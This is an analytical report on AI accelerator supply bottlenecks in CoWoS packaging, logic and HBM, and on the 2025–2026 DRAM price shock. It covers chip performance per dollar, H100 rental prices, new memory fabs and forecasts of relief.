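Epoch AI bases its supply figures for CoWoS, logic and HBM on different kinds of evidence. For CoWoS, it draws a straight line between the year-end estimates in the table. For logic, it divides TSMC's revenue from 3- and 5-nanometer wafers by an estimated price per wafer, then assumes that TSMC has about 90 percent of the world's capacity. For HBM, it takes Micron's estimates of the whole market's value, $18 billion in 2024 and $35 billion in 2025, and splits them into quarterly figures using suppliers' results.

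| Share used by the four designers | Q4 2024 | Q1 2025 | Q4 2025 | All of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoWoS capacity | 98% | 99% | 84% | 87% |
| HBM sales | 64% | 85% | 97% | 90% |

AI accelerators used only about 7 percent of advanced logic in 2024 and 10 percent in 2025. Nvidia alone used 58.5 percent of CoWoS packaging and 69 percent of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in 2025.

To measure the uncertainty, Epoch AI ran the calculation 10,000 times with different values for yields, prices, capacity and other unknowns. According to its *FAQ*, Epoch AI is fairly confident in the annual figures but less confident in the quarterly ones, which depend on exactly when a chip used each input. The CoWoS estimate for the first quarter of 2025 is especially doubtful because in many runs the four companies used more capacity than existed. A separate Epoch AI analysis with different timing assumptions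 gives more than 90 percent for both CoWoS and HBM in 2025 and about 12 percent for logic.

Outside estimates mostly agree with Epoch AI's. JP Morgan put Nvidia's use of CoWoS in 2024 at 192,000 wafers, and Epoch AI put it at 187,000. The estimates for Google's chips are further apart. For 2025, JP Morgan attributed 96,000 wafers to Broadcom, Google's manufacturing partner, while Epoch AI attributed 81,000 to Google. JP Morgan's figure may include chips that Broadcom made for other customers. SemiWiki supplied both capacity figures for Epoch AI's model and market shares for checking it, so some of the agreement is not independent confirmation.

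Using packaging capacity and HBM also didn't always lead to more computing. Nvidia reportedly had about 700,000 finished H200 accelerators in stock at the end of 2025, which it probably hoped to sell in China once the US government allowed it. Those chips had already used up some of both that could have gone into other accelerators.

### From packaging to memory

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) identifies packaging as the main bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025, and memory after that. The shares in the table fit this account, but they don't measure scarcity in the same way. Epoch AI compares the use of CoWoS with TSMC's capacity, so a fall to 84 percent could mean that some lines were idle. It compares the use of HBM with total HBM sales, so the four designers could have bought 97 percent even in a glut, if other buyers wanted little.

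Part of the increase in their HBM share came from US export controls that took effect in December 2024 and cut off most Chinese buyers. Samsung shipped an estimated 7 million stacks to China that month as customers there rushed to stock up. Better evidence of a shortage is that SK Hynix and Micron sold all the HBM they could make in 2025, and that customers have reportedly offered to pay for new SK Hynix production lines.

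Newer accelerators also needed more memory. Nvidia's H100 has 80 gigabytes of HBM, the H200 has 141 and the B300 has 288. The four designers' spending on HBM rose from $12.1 billion in 2024 to $31.5 billion in 2025. According to Epoch AI, memory's share of their chips' component costs rose from 52 to 63 percent between early 2024 and late 2025, while packaging's share fell from 19 to 15 percent.

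TechSoda's *Cortex Advisory Research Note #3* cites a TrendForce estimate that CoWoS supply was still about 20 percent short in early 2026 and would be about 10 percent short by the end of the year. This is hard to reconcile with idle lines in late 2025. Companies outside Epoch AI's four may have used most of the remaining capacity. The idle lines may also have been for the older version of CoWoS, which became easier to get, while the newer version that Nvidia's Blackwell chips need stayed scarce. Shortfall estimates based on orders can also be too high, as in 2021, when buyers ordered more chips than they needed.

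### Why logic was easier to get

A company that cannot wait for new factories can try to take existing supply from other buyers. If the four designers had taken everything that others used in 2025, they would have gained only about 15 percent more CoWoS packaging and 11 percent more HBM. But they could have doubled their use of advanced logic if other customers had given up only about 11 percent of their wafers.

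AI companies could also afford to pay more than phone and PC makers. Their logic dies cost about $7 billion in 2025, so even doubling the wafer price would have added less than 4 percent to worldwide spending on AI chips. Epoch AI therefore calls logic a softer constraint, because designers could more easily outbid other customers.

There is little direct evidence that AI chip designers and other customers bid against each other for TSMC's wafers. TSMC describes its pricing as "strategic, not opportunistic" and plans capacity with customers at least two to three years ahead. Its revenue from phone chips grew by 11 percent in 2025, while revenue from high-performance computing, which includes AI, grew by 48 percent. AI chip designers may have gained most of their extra wafers from new capacity and higher output, without displacing other customers.

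Logic chips had become harder to get by January 2026. Wei said cloud companies had told him that TSMC's silicon was now their bottleneck. TSMC was converting 5-nanometer lines to 3-nanometer production. SemiAnalysis' *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* also lists 3-nanometer wafers and memory among the biggest constraints. Nvidia's next generation of accelerators, Rubin, uses the 3-nanometer process, which many phone and PC chips also need.

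### Performance per dollar from 2023 to 2025

Epoch AI measures the performance per dollar of all the AI chips sold in a quarter by dividing their combined performance by what buyers spent on them:

performance per dollar = Σ(performance × units) / Σ(price × units).

Performance here means a chip's peak operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation, so a chip doesn't score higher just because it uses less precise numbers.

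The table gives inflation-adjusted quarterly averages calculated from Epoch AI's data. A value of 1 is the performance per dollar of an H100 at its 2025 price. Blackwell here means Nvidia's GB200 and GB300.

| Quarter | Average performance per dollar | H100 and H200 share of spending | Blackwell share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2023 | 0.92 | 48% | 0% |
| Q4 2023 | 0.89 | 86% | 0% |
| Q2 2024 | 0.98 | 70% | 0% |
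| Q4 2024 | 1.29 | 51% | 20% |
| Q2 2025 | 1.96 | 14% | 60% |
| Q4 2025 | 2.32 | 1% | 79% |

Performance per dollar grew about 6 percent a year until mid-2024, then at a rate that would roughly double it each year. Epoch AI estimates overall growth at 49 percent a year, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 36 to 66 percent. The estimate also depends on the method, since comparing only the first and last quarters gives about 40 percent a year. In the final quarter of 2025, when most buyers had moved to Blackwell, performance per dollar rose only 2.5 percent.

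Epoch AI uses one typical price for most chips (only the H100 and H200 have a different price each year), so its series shows the effect of new chips better than the effect of a shortage. Epoch AI also values Google's and Amazon's chips at roughly what the companies pay their manufacturing partners, which makes them look cheap next to Nvidia's. Peak performance doesn't account for memory, so the H200 counts as no better than the H100, although its extra HBM makes it faster at many AI tasks. The data end in 2025, so they don't show how the memory shortage affected prices in 2026.

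### Why progress paused until mid-2024

The simplest explanation for the flat period is that most buyers were buying the same chip, the H100, so average performance per dollar could hardly rise until its successor, the GB200, arrived about two years later. The gap between the A100 and the H100 had been at least as long. From the H100 in early 2023 to the GB200 in late 2024, performance per dollar grew by about 55 percent a year.

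Export controls also held the average down. By the second quarter of 2024, a tenth of spending went to the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia made for China to comply with US rules. It offered about a third of the H100's performance per dollar. Without the H20, the average would have grown about 12 percent a year from early 2023 to mid-2024 instead of 5 percent, comparing the first and last quarters of that period.

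The shortage probably did more to raise the price of the H100 than to slow growth after its launch. Epoch AI puts the chip's price at $30,000 in 2023 and $26,000 in 2025. If the later price was the normal one, buyers in 2023 overpaid by about 15 percent. That is equivalent to a lag of about five months in performance per dollar, if performance per dollar doubles every 2.1 years.

Nvidia's profits suggest a larger effect. Its gross margin rose from 63.3 percent in the quarter ending in January 2023 to 76 percent a year later. At the earlier margin, a chip that cost the same to make would have sold for 35 percent less, which implies a lag of about 15 months. This estimate is probably too high, because the margin covers the whole company, whose sales were shifting toward data-center products, and because Nvidia could also charge more when it had few strong competitors.

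The timing is further evidence that the packaging shortage did not cause most of the pause. By Epoch AI's estimates, CoWoS capacity was tightest in the last quarter of 2024 and the first quarter of 2025, when performance per dollar was rising fastest. The shortage also did not stop buyers from getting far more computing. They spent seven times as much on AI chips in the second quarter of 2024 as in the first quarter of 2023, and would presumably have bought more chips if TSMC could have packaged them.

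## The memory shortage of 2025–2026

In late 2025 the memory shortage spread from HBM to the ordinary DRAM in servers, PCs and phones. Within a year, the contract price of ordinary DRAM rose about fivefold, whereas the price of a 256K chip in the late 1980s rose 2.4-fold over three years. AI data centers caused most of the extra demand. Supply could not keep up because memory makers had cut investment during the last glut and each bit of HBM uses about three times as much wafer capacity as a bit of ordinary DRAM. DRAM cells had also become much harder to shrink, so makers needed more wafers to increase output.

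### Contract prices from late 2025 to late 2026

The table shows TrendForce's figures for contract prices of conventional DRAM (all DRAM except HBM). They come from TrendForce's *Global DRAM Revenue Jumps 30.9% in 3Q25* (2025), Evertiq's *Price rally lifts 4Q25 DRAM revenue 29.4% QoQ*, TelecomLead's *DRAM Revenue Soars 81% to $97 bn*, TrendForce's *AI Server Demand to Drive Memory Contract Price Increases in 2Q26* (2026), Evertiq's *DRAM industry revenue surges 59.5% in Q2 as supply lags demand* (2026) and Evertiq's *DRAM revenue jumps 24.5% as cloud giants keep ordering* (2026). The last column compounds the midpoints of the ranges.

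| Quarter | Change in contract price | Industry revenue, including HBM | Price level (Q3 2025 = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2025 | no data | $41.4 billion | 100 |
| Q4 2025 | +45–50% | $53.6 billion | 150 |
| Q1 2026 | +93–98% | $97.0 billion | 290 |
| Q2 2026 | +58–63% (forecast) | $154.7 billion | 460 |
| Q3 2026 | +13–18% (estimate) | $192.6 billion | 530 |
| Q4 2026 | +10–15% (forecast) | no data | 600 |

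TrendForce underestimated the first increases in DRAM prices. *Tight DRAM Supply to Boost DDR5 Contract Prices* (2025) reports that in late October TrendForce raised its forecast for the fourth quarter of 2025 from 8–13 percent to 18–23 percent. The actual increase was more than twice as large. For the first quarter of 2026, TrendForce raised its forecast from 55–60 percent to 90–95 percent, which was still slightly too low. According to Evertiq's *DRAMpocalypse*, TrendForce expected PC memory prices to more than double in that quarter, the largest quarterly rise on record.

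Higher contract prices take time to raise the average price that makers receive. TrendForce's contract price for all DRAM, including HBM, rose by 50 to 55 percent in the fourth quarter of 2025, but revenue rose by only 29 percent and shipments changed little. The average selling price rose by about 40 percent at Samsung but by only 17 percent at Micron, which had settled its contracts earlier, according to Evertiq.

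Prices of individual products rose similarly over the year. The contract price of a 16-gigabit chip of DDR5, the standard memory in new PCs and servers, rose from $8.70 in October 2025 to $48 in September 2026, according to TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets*. An older DDR4 chip rose from $1.30 in September 2023, at the bottom of the glut, to $27.50 in October 2026, which is 21 times as high and more than three times its 2018 peak. DDR4's rise overstates the general increase, however, because the largest makers are moving production to newer types of memory.

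### Why HBM uses so many wafers

Micron told investors in 2024 that HBM3E, the HBM generation then entering production, needed about three times as much wafer capacity per bit as DDR5. It expected the ratio to be higher for the next generation, HBM4. TrendForce's *Diverging Memory Market Outlook in 2027 as DRAM Supply Remains Tight* (2026) also reports that HBM needs significantly more wafers, but gives no ratio.

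An HBM die holds fewer bits in the same area because it needs room for vertical wires and for the circuits of its very wide connection to the processor. Stacking the dies then causes further losses, since one bad layer can ruin a whole stack. If each of 12 layers has a 98 percent chance of going on without a fault, only 0.98^12, or 78 percent, of the stacks work. If an HBM wafer also starts with 45 percent as many bits as an ordinary wafer, the finished stacks contain about 35 percent as many. (Makers don't publish these rates, so the numbers only illustrate how a ratio of about three can arise.)

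Let W be the number of wafers, b the number of bits on an ordinary wafer, and s the share of wafers that makers use for HBM. Total output is then

bits = W·b·(1 − s + s/3) = W·b·(1 − 2s/3).

A wafer of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) holds a third as much memory as an ordinary wafer, so every three percentage points of capacity that move to HBM remove two points of total output. If the industry has 100 wafers and each ordinary wafer holds one unit of memory, raising HBM's share from 10 to 25 percent cuts total output by 10 units, from about 93 to 83.

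| | 10 wafers for HBM | 25 wafers for HBM | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DRAM | 90 | 75 | −17% |
| HBM | 3.3 | 8.3 | +150% |
| Total | 93.3 | 83.3 | −11% |

Makers would need 15 more wafers to bring ordinary DRAM back to 90 units without making less HBM. The supply of memory for PCs can therefore shrink even when every fab is running at full capacity.

Whether makers want to shift wafers to HBM depends on its price. If a wafer yields a third as many bits of HBM as of ordinary DRAM, it brings in more money as HBM only when HBM sells for more than three times as much per bit. In the second quarter of 2025, HBM3E cost more than four times as much as DDR5, so an HBM wafer sold for at least a third more, though it also cost more to process and package. DDR5 prices then rose sharply while HBM contract prices fell. In October 2026, a director at the research firm Counterpoint put DRAM at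 about $2 per gigabit, with HBM4 heading toward $4. At those prices, an HBM wafer would bring in a third less than an ordinary one.

HBM therefore helps explain why ordinary memory was scarce when demand jumped, but it explains less of what followed. By early 2026, makers had a reason to move wafers back to DDR5, as TrendForce had predicted in October 2025. Yet HBM revenue kept growing, and in the third quarter of 2026 it was almost twice that of a year earlier, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Le chiffre d'affaires mondial de la DRAM bondit de 369 %* (2026). Makers may have had delivery commitments, or valued their relationships with AI accelerator designers more than one year's profit.

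### Low investment and cells that barely shrink

SK Hynix and Micron cut investment during the 2022–2023 glut, and those cuts were still limiting supply when AI demand took off. Patel and colleagues add that even during the pandemic boom, memory makers mostly upgraded existing lines instead of building new fabs, because they remembered the downturn of 2018–2019. By the end of the third quarter of 2025, the makers had almost no stock left.

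Upgrading existing lines also adds less memory than it once did, because DRAM capacitors have become hard to shrink. Density grew by about 58 percent a year in the industry's best decade but by only about 7 percent a year in the most recent one. If demand for bits grows by 20 percent a year, makers now need about 12 percent more wafers every year, which eventually requires new fabs. At the old pace, they would have needed no extra wafers. Makers can still gain a lot by moving a line from an old process to the newest one, as Samsung does with its 1c process, but each line can make that jump only once and loses output during the conversion.

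If a wafer costs the same to process, doubling density in ten years lowers the cost per bit by only about 7 percent a year. AI Impacts found that prices fell by 15 percent a year even in the slower period after 2010, so part of that decline must have come from cheaper processing, lower margins or larger fabs. Patel and colleagues conclude that DRAM prices now depend more on how much capacity makers add than on better technology. This makes a shortage harder to end, because better technology no longer lowers prices much while buyers wait for new fabs.

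In early 2026, memory makers converted some production lines from flash to DRAM because DRAM was more profitable, even though orders for flash already exceeded what they could produce. This helped DRAM buyers but left less flash for SSDs.

### Servers for AI agents

At first, cloud companies needed extra memory mainly for servers with AI accelerators. In late 2025 they also began to order much more for general-purpose servers. Counterpoint attributes this to AI agents, which carry out long tasks by running other programs. Much of that work runs on ordinary processors (CPUs) with ordinary DRAM.

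According to Counterpoint, AI data centers used to have four GPUs for every CPU, but now have two and may approach one. In Nvidia's Vera Rubin systems, each CPU socket has 1.5 terabytes of DRAM, almost three times as much as in the previous generation. A data center that went from four GPUs per CPU to two and also made this memory upgrade would need about six times as much ordinary DRAM for each GPU. Most installed systems are older, so this is an extreme case, but it shows how demand could exceed forecasts that assumed a fixed amount of memory per server.

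The number of servers also grew faster than analysts expected. In October 2025 TrendForce predicted that server shipments would grow about 4 percent in 2026. By July 2026 it had raised that figure to 17 percent. This is good evidence that a large part of the shock came from demand, since a memory maker that had planned for 4 percent growth would have been short of capacity even without HBM.

Some of the demand is advance buying. North American cloud companies signed multi-year supply agreements and then ordered additional server modules. Evertiq calls these additional orders the main reason contract prices rose in the third quarter of 2026. PC makers are also buying aggressively because they expect even tighter supply in 2027, according to Evertiq's *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (2026). Nobody has published a reliable estimate of how much of this memory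 buyers are storing.

Even a small amount of stockpiling would matter. TrendForce estimated in July that supply in 2026 would fall only 1 to 2 percent short of demand, though the gap would have been larger if high prices had not already reduced demand for phones and PCs. One week's use is about 2 percent of a year's, so if buyers added an average of one extra week of stock during 2026, that could account for the whole gap. Buyers who are building up stocks now will need to buy less memory later, as happened in 2022.

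### The average price and the lag behind trend

Counterpoint found that DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 369 percent higher than a year earlier, at nearly $200 billion. It put the average price at $1.90 per gigabit and the growth in shipments at about 4 percent. The 4 percent is growth from the second quarter, as 钛媒体's *机构：三季度全球DRAM营收逼近2000亿美元，同比大增369%* states. Some news reports mistakenly treat it as growth over a year, which would mean that the average price rose by 351 percent (4.69/1.04 = 4.51).

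To find the yearly rise in price, one has to assume how much shipments grew over the year. If they grew by a fraction g, then

price ratio = 4.69/(1 + g).

If memory prices were on trend a year earlier, the lag is one year plus ln(price ratio)/r, because the trend price also fell during that year. The table uses the two rates of decline AI Impacts found, 15 percent a year since 2010 and 36 percent a year over the long run.

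| Assumed growth in shipments | Average price compared with a year earlier | Lag behind the 15% trend | Lag behind the 36% trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 4.5 times | 10.3 years | 4.4 years |
| 10% | 4.3 times | 9.9 years | 4.2 years |
| 20% | 3.9 times | 9.4 years | 4.1 years |

Growth of around 10 percent seems reasonable, since shipments barely changed in late 2025 and grew only modestly in the second quarter of 2026. The exact figure hardly affects the lag, which depends far more on the choice of trend. The slower trend is the better guide to what buyers could have expected in 2025. Measured against that trend, one year of shortage set memory prices back by about ten years.

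By Farmer and Lafond's estimates for DRAM, a price increase of this size in one year is about five standard deviations above the average yearly change. If yearly changes in memory prices followed a normal distribution, this would almost never happen, so they more likely follow a distribution with much larger extremes.

A changing product mix can also move the average price. Suppose HBM makes up a tenth of the bits sold and costs four times as much per bit as ordinary DRAM. If its share rises to 15 percent, the average price rises by 12 percent even though no product has become more expensive. In the same quarter, SK Hynix's average price per bit of flash memory rose by a little over 20 percent while shipments stayed flat, because its sales had shifted toward expensive data-center drives, according to Choi (2026), in *Q3 2026 NAND Revenue Jumps 23% to a Record*.

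For DRAM, the average probably understates the increase for most buyers. In a year, revenue rose by 500 percent for DDR memory and almost 400 percent for LPDDR, the low-power type used in phones, while HBM revenue nearly doubled. If ordinary memory revenue grew about 5.5-fold overall, HBM's share of revenue fell from roughly 23 to 10 percent. That growth rate is consistent with TrendForce's figures, in which the contract price of ordinary DRAM was about 5.3 times its level a year earlier.

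Comparing this boom with the previous one avoids measuring from an arbitrary year. Counterpoint put the price of server memory at about $1 per gigabit at the 2018 peak. The average price of DRAM is now almost twice that, so memory is more than eight years behind any downward price trend that starts at that peak. On the 15 percent trend, the lag is about 12 years. But that trend is adjusted for inflation, and if general prices have risen by a third since 2018, the lag shrinks to about ten years. The comparison is rough because the 2018 price is for server modules and the current one covers all DRAM.

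### Phones and PCs

A laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory needs eight 16-gigabit chips. These cost about $70 at October 2025 contract prices and $384 by September 2026, more than many buyers used to pay for an inexpensive laptop. Large PC makers with older agreements may have paid less.

Phone and PC shipments fell by about 20 percent, according to TechRadar. PC makers have cut SSD capacity in their mainstream models to save money. Phone makers are mostly using up their stocks of flash memory and buying only enough to stay on good terms with suppliers. TrendForce expects phone and laptop shipments to fall again in 2027 as higher retail prices discourage people from replacing old devices.

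Samsung has both gained and lost from the shortage. It reported a record operating profit of 107.4 trillion won (about $80 billion) for the third quarter of 2026, but its phone and network division made a loss.

Consumers are unlikely to get much relief while data centers can outbid them. TrendForce thinks the supply of PC memory could fall outright in 2027 as makers move more capacity to servers. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called it "quite terrible" that so much of the world's limited DRAM was in personal computers, but later said people had taken the remark out of context.

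### Did suppliers hold back?

A cut in supply alone would have raised memory prices but reduced shipments. Makers instead shipped more memory in 2026 at several times the price, so demand must have increased. Supplier restraint could still have made the shortage worse by slowing the growth of output.

*DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%* (Han, 2026) gives the most direct account of manufacturers holding back supply, describing restricted shipments in October. Industry sources expected supply from the leading makers to shrink by 30 to 50 percent for two to three quarters. A fall that large can hardly apply to the whole market, because shipments grew in the third quarter and TrendForce expected them to grow again in the fourth. The sources may have been describing their own allocations, which could shrink sharply if makers gave priority to cloud companies.

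Slow investment is a more plausible form of restraint, but after the losses of 2023 each maker had its own reasons to invest slowly. A company that expects the boom to end in two years could reasonably decide not to build, even if its rivals build as much as they can.

Buyers have some reason to suspect coordination. Samsung, Hynix, Infineon and Elpida pleaded guilty in the United States to fixing DRAM prices between 1999 and 2002. After the boom of 2017–2018, buyers sued Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron, alleging that they had colluded to limit output. A US appeals court upheld the dismissal of that case in 2022 because the companies' behavior was also consistent with each acting on its own.

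The price increases of 2025–2026 again don't show by themselves whether DRAM makers colluded. When every maker has full fabs and empty warehouses, none can win customers by cutting prices, so all of them raise prices without an agreement. In one year, Samsung's share of DRAM revenue rose from 33 to 38 percent while Micron's fell from 26 to 21 percent, which is weak evidence against a cartel. Settling the question would require evidence of communication between the companies.

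### New fabs and the growth of CXMT

In the short run, memory makers are getting more output from existing fabs by moving to newer processes and switching lines between products less often. Several plan to add capacity in 2027, but construction and equipment installation will delay a meaningful increase until the second half of the year. Since wafers then take months to process, TrendForce expects little extra output before 2028. The table lists the main projects with the dates that the companies or the press had given by early 2026, some of which may have changed.

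| Company | Site | Expected start of production |
|---|---|---|
| SK Hynix | M15X, Cheongju, South Korea | 2026 |
| SK Hynix | First fab in Yongin, South Korea | 2027 |
| Micron | First new fab in Boise, Idaho | Mid-2027 |
| Micron | Tongluo, Taiwan | Second half of 2027 |
| Samsung | P5, Pyeongtaek, South Korea | 2028 |
| Micron | Hiroshima, Japan | About 2028 |
| Micron | Second new fab in Boise, Idaho | End of 2028 |
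| Micron | Clay, New York | 2030 |

Micron can use the Tongluo site relatively soon because it agreed to buy an existing fab there from the Taiwanese chipmaker PSMC. Some of the new capacity will make HBM, so total output will grow more slowly than the number of wafers.

The Chinese maker CXMT has gained the most ground during the shortage. Its revenue doubled from $7.3 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to $14.6 billion in the second. Counterpoint put CXMT's market share at 9 percent in the third quarter, up from 5 percent a year earlier. CXMT's revenue therefore grew more than eightfold in a year, while the market grew less than fivefold.

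CXMT's output grew much less than its revenue. The company sells mostly ordinary DRAM, whose revenue grew about 5.5-fold across the industry. If CXMT's prices rose as much as its rivals' did, its shipments grew about 50 percent faster than the industry's. That is still a large increase, but the estimate is uncertain because the market shares are rounded. In December 2025, CXMT applied to raise 29.5 billion yuan on the Shanghai stock market, partly to upgrade its production lines.

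Castellano (2026), in *DRAM Giants Get Rich as China Builds a Threat*, argues that new Chinese capacity could end the conditions that make the three large makers so profitable. High prices helped Korean firms enter the market in a similar way in the late 1980s. But the share held by China's CXMT slipped by about a point in the third quarter of 2026, and Counterpoint expects more pressure on it as rivals ship expensive HBM4. US export controls also limit the equipment CXMT can buy. CXMT could therefore relieve the shortage of PC and phone memory sooner than the shortage of HBM.

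### Forecasts of relief

Price increases have already slowed. According to TrendForce, this is because prices rose so much in earlier quarters, long-term agreements cap prices on nearly half of the volume purchased, and PC and phone makers can't absorb much more. The average increase understates how tight the rest of the market is, because it includes the capped prices. If those stay flat in the fourth quarter, other prices must rise by 20 to 30 percent to produce an average increase of 10 to 15 percent.

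Forecasts of when prices will fall differ by years:

| Source | Forecast |
|---|---|
| Counterpoint, November 2026 | Prices stay strong through 2027 |
| TrendForce, November 2026 | Prices stabilize in 2027 and fall in 2028 |
| Peter Shu, chairman of Transcend, 2026 | Prices level off, with little chance of a decline |
| Some suppliers | Shortage lasts until about 2030 |
| Chen Li-bai, chairman of Adata, July 2026 | Shortage could last another decade |

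The Counterpoint forecast comes from 凤凰网's *全球DRAM营收同比暴增369%* (2026), TrendForce's from Morales's *Memory shortage could ease years earlier than RAM makers claim* (2026), and Chen's from Udinmwen's *Adata boss predicts memory shortages and soaring DRAM prices will persist* (2026). TrendForce's view of 2027 is less settled than it appears in the table. In July it expected the gap between supply and demand to widen in 2027, and in early November it expected price increases to speed up again in the first quarter.

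TrendForce's date is the most plausible because it coincides with the opening of the new fabs. According to Patel and colleagues, previous memory booms turned into downturns within one or two years, though they expect this one to last longer. A ten-year shortage would be unprecedented, and memory sellers benefit when customers believe they must sign long agreements now. However, TrendForce underestimated the price increases of late 2025 and could be underestimating demand again.

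Demand may fall before new supply arrives. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) predicts that large cloud companies' investment will rise by 98 percent in 2026 and 50 percent in 2027, with memory's share growing from 47 to 68 percent. These figures imply that spending on everything else, including processors and buildings, will fall by about 9 percent in 2027. Cloud companies would be paying much higher prices for memory while spending less on the equipment that uses it. They may well cut their memory orders before that happens, especially since some already spend more cash than they bring in.

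The flash memory shortage may ease sooner. TrendForce expects new flash capacity to exceed demand growth in 2027 and put downward pressure on prices in the second half of that year. For DRAM, Howell's *Beyond the Memory Cycle* (2026) points to the risk of future overcapacity, which is how earlier shortages ended.

Even a deep glut might not undo the whole increase. A 68 percent fall, like that of the common DDR4 chip between 2021 and 2023, would bring the average DRAM price from $1.90 to about $0.60 per gigabit, still more than a third above its level in the third quarter of 2025. If that happened by the end of 2028, memory prices would be about five years behind the 15 percent trend.

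## What the memory shortage has done to AI computing

AI companies caused much of the memory shortage of 2025–2026, and it has raised their own costs. The one-year rental price of an Nvidia H100 accelerator rose by almost 40 percent between October 2025 and March 2026, and many servers with Nvidia's newest chips will cost over 15 percent more in early 2027. But companies kept adding computing power about as fast as before, and the amount of work their chips could do for AI agents grew even faster.

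### How much computing power companies added

Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. In 2023 it grew roughly sixfold. The memory shortage can't explain the slowdown, which came more than a year before DRAM prices rose sharply. Growth in 2023 was unusually fast because customers rushed to buy the new H100.

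Some signs suggest that growth has slowed further since 2024, but they are not statistically significant. They could also reflect a lull between chip generations, since Nvidia had recorded no sales of its new Rubin chips by the time its quarter ended in July 2026. Growth may still have slowed slightly. At 2.2-fold a year, sales after one year would be only 12 percent lower than at 2.5-fold, and estimates based largely on company revenue could easily miss a difference that small.

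Shipments of Google's chips show no sign of a slowdown. Broadcom, which supplies the chips, shipped about 800,000 in its third fiscal quarter of 2026, roughly 65 percent more than in the previous quarter, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Their combined computing power doubled to the equivalent of 2 million H100s. However, one company's results are weak evidence about the whole market, because Google may have secured memory that other buyers wanted.

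The largest data centers have also kept growing. Epoch AI found that the record for computing power at a single site had doubled every seven months since August 2024, a rate of about 3.3-fold a year. Companies order chips long before a site opens, so the record would be slow to reflect a shortage.

### What it costs to rent an accelerator

Rental prices for the H100 are a useful measure because the chip stays the same, so a higher price can't be due to a better product. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* describes a monthly survey of more than 100 cloud companies and other buyers and sellers of computing. It focuses on one-year contracts because most customers rent for at least six months. (SemiAnalysis also arranges some rentals itself, so it knows the market well but isn't a neutral observer.)

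The table gives hourly prices per GPU from SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*. The contract column shows the middle half of prices in the survey. The composite combines the survey with prices from cloud companies and rental marketplaces and gives the largest clouds the most weight.

| Period | One-year H100 contract | Composite H100 price |
|---|---|---|
| First half of 2023 | $2.70–3.40 | no data |
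| Second half of 2023 | $2.65–3.30 | $6.62 |
| Second quarter of 2024 | $2.20–2.50 | $4.77 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | $1.80–2.10 | $3.34 |
| October 2025 | $1.45–1.95 | $2.84 |
| January 2026 | $1.50–2.05 | $2.82 |
| March 2026 | $2.00–2.70 | $2.80 |
| April 2026 | $2.10–2.70 | no data |

The midpoint of the contract prices fell from $3.05 in early 2023 to $1.70 in October 2025, or about 21 percent a year. It then rose to $2.35 in March 2026 and $2.40 in April, roughly what renters had paid two years earlier. By the measure used for other shortages, that put renters about two years behind the trend.

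The composite price, most recently $2.82 on a date SemiAnalysis doesn't give, hardly moved during the same months. One likely reason is that providers seldom change the price of on-demand rentals, which customers can start and stop at will, so they run out of GPUs when demand rises. On-demand H100s cost $2.20 to $3.00 in January and were sold out from February to April. As with graphics cards in 2021, customers couldn't count on finding one at the posted price.

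In August 2026, the median posted on-demand price was $3.38 for an H100 and $7.98 for a B300, one of Nvidia's newest chips on the market, according to figures from the research firm AIMultiple cited in *Blackwell & Vera Rubin GPU Price Increase 2027* (Narahari, 2026). These figures don't show whether contract prices kept rising after April. H100s had probably become easier to find, since about half of H100 listings had confirmed stock, compared with at most 28 percent for the B300. Narahari writes for Akash, which sells GPU rentals, but the figures cover 69 providers.

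H100 rents rose because customers wanted more computing than was available. SemiAnalysis attributes this demand mainly to the spread of AI agents and image and video generators. Anthropic's annualized revenue, for example, rose from $9 billion to more than $25 billion in about a quarter. Higher memory prices did not raise the cost of H100s that were already in data centers, because their owners had paid for the memory years earlier.

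Memory still contributed indirectly to the rise in GPU rents. In early 2026, server makers raised their prices by much more than their costs had risen, to protect themselves against further increases. Some cloud companies then delayed or abandoned new clusters, which left more customers competing for the GPUs already installed. SemiAnalysis doesn't estimate how many clusters this affected, so it is hard to say how much of the rise was due to memory.

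### Price increases for 2027

The memory shortage affects new hardware more directly. In August 2026, Nvidia's large customers learned that many servers shipping in early 2027 would cost over 15 percent more, according to a Bloomberg report in Fortune, *Nvidia customers notified about AI-related price hikes above 15%* (2026). The increases apply to the current Grace Blackwell systems and the new Vera Rubin systems, and depend on how much memory each system has. Narahari cites another report, by The Information, of an increase of around 17 percent, which would add at least $5 billion to the cost of a one-gigawatt data center.

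The new generation also uses far more memory. Morgan Stanley estimated in May that a rack of 72 Rubin GPUs would cost about $7.8 million, compared with $4.0 million for a rack of B300s. Memory accounts for $1.6 million of the $3.8 million difference. That $1.6 million probably excludes HBM, because Nvidia sells its GPUs with HBM attached and the estimate lists GPUs separately from memory.

A Rubin rack holds 54 terabytes of low-power DRAM, compared with 17 in a first-generation Blackwell rack. If the B300 rack also holds 17 terabytes and the estimate covers only low-power DRAM, the cost per gigabyte rose by about 70 percent and the rest of the increase came from using more memory.

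The Rubin rack costs about twice as much as the B300 rack, so it still improves performance per dollar if it does more than about twice as much work. Higher memory prices reduce the improvement buyers would otherwise get from a new generation, but may not eliminate it.

### How much a doubling of HBM prices would matter

HBM is the largest component cost of an AI accelerator. Epoch AI estimates that HBM's share of component costs in chips designed by Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon rose from 52 percent in early 2024 to 63 percent in late 2025. Total spending on these chips' components rose from about $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025.

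These estimates are quite uncertain. Varying only the cost of HBM gives a range of 48 to 56 percent for the first date and 60 to 67 percent for the second. If the cost of every other component is also set to the opposite extreme, the ranges widen to 42–62 and 54–73 percent and overlap slightly. A real increase is still very likely, because newer chips have much more memory. The figures end before most of the 2026 price increases, so they show how dependent accelerators had become on HBM but don't measure how the shortage affected accelerator costs.

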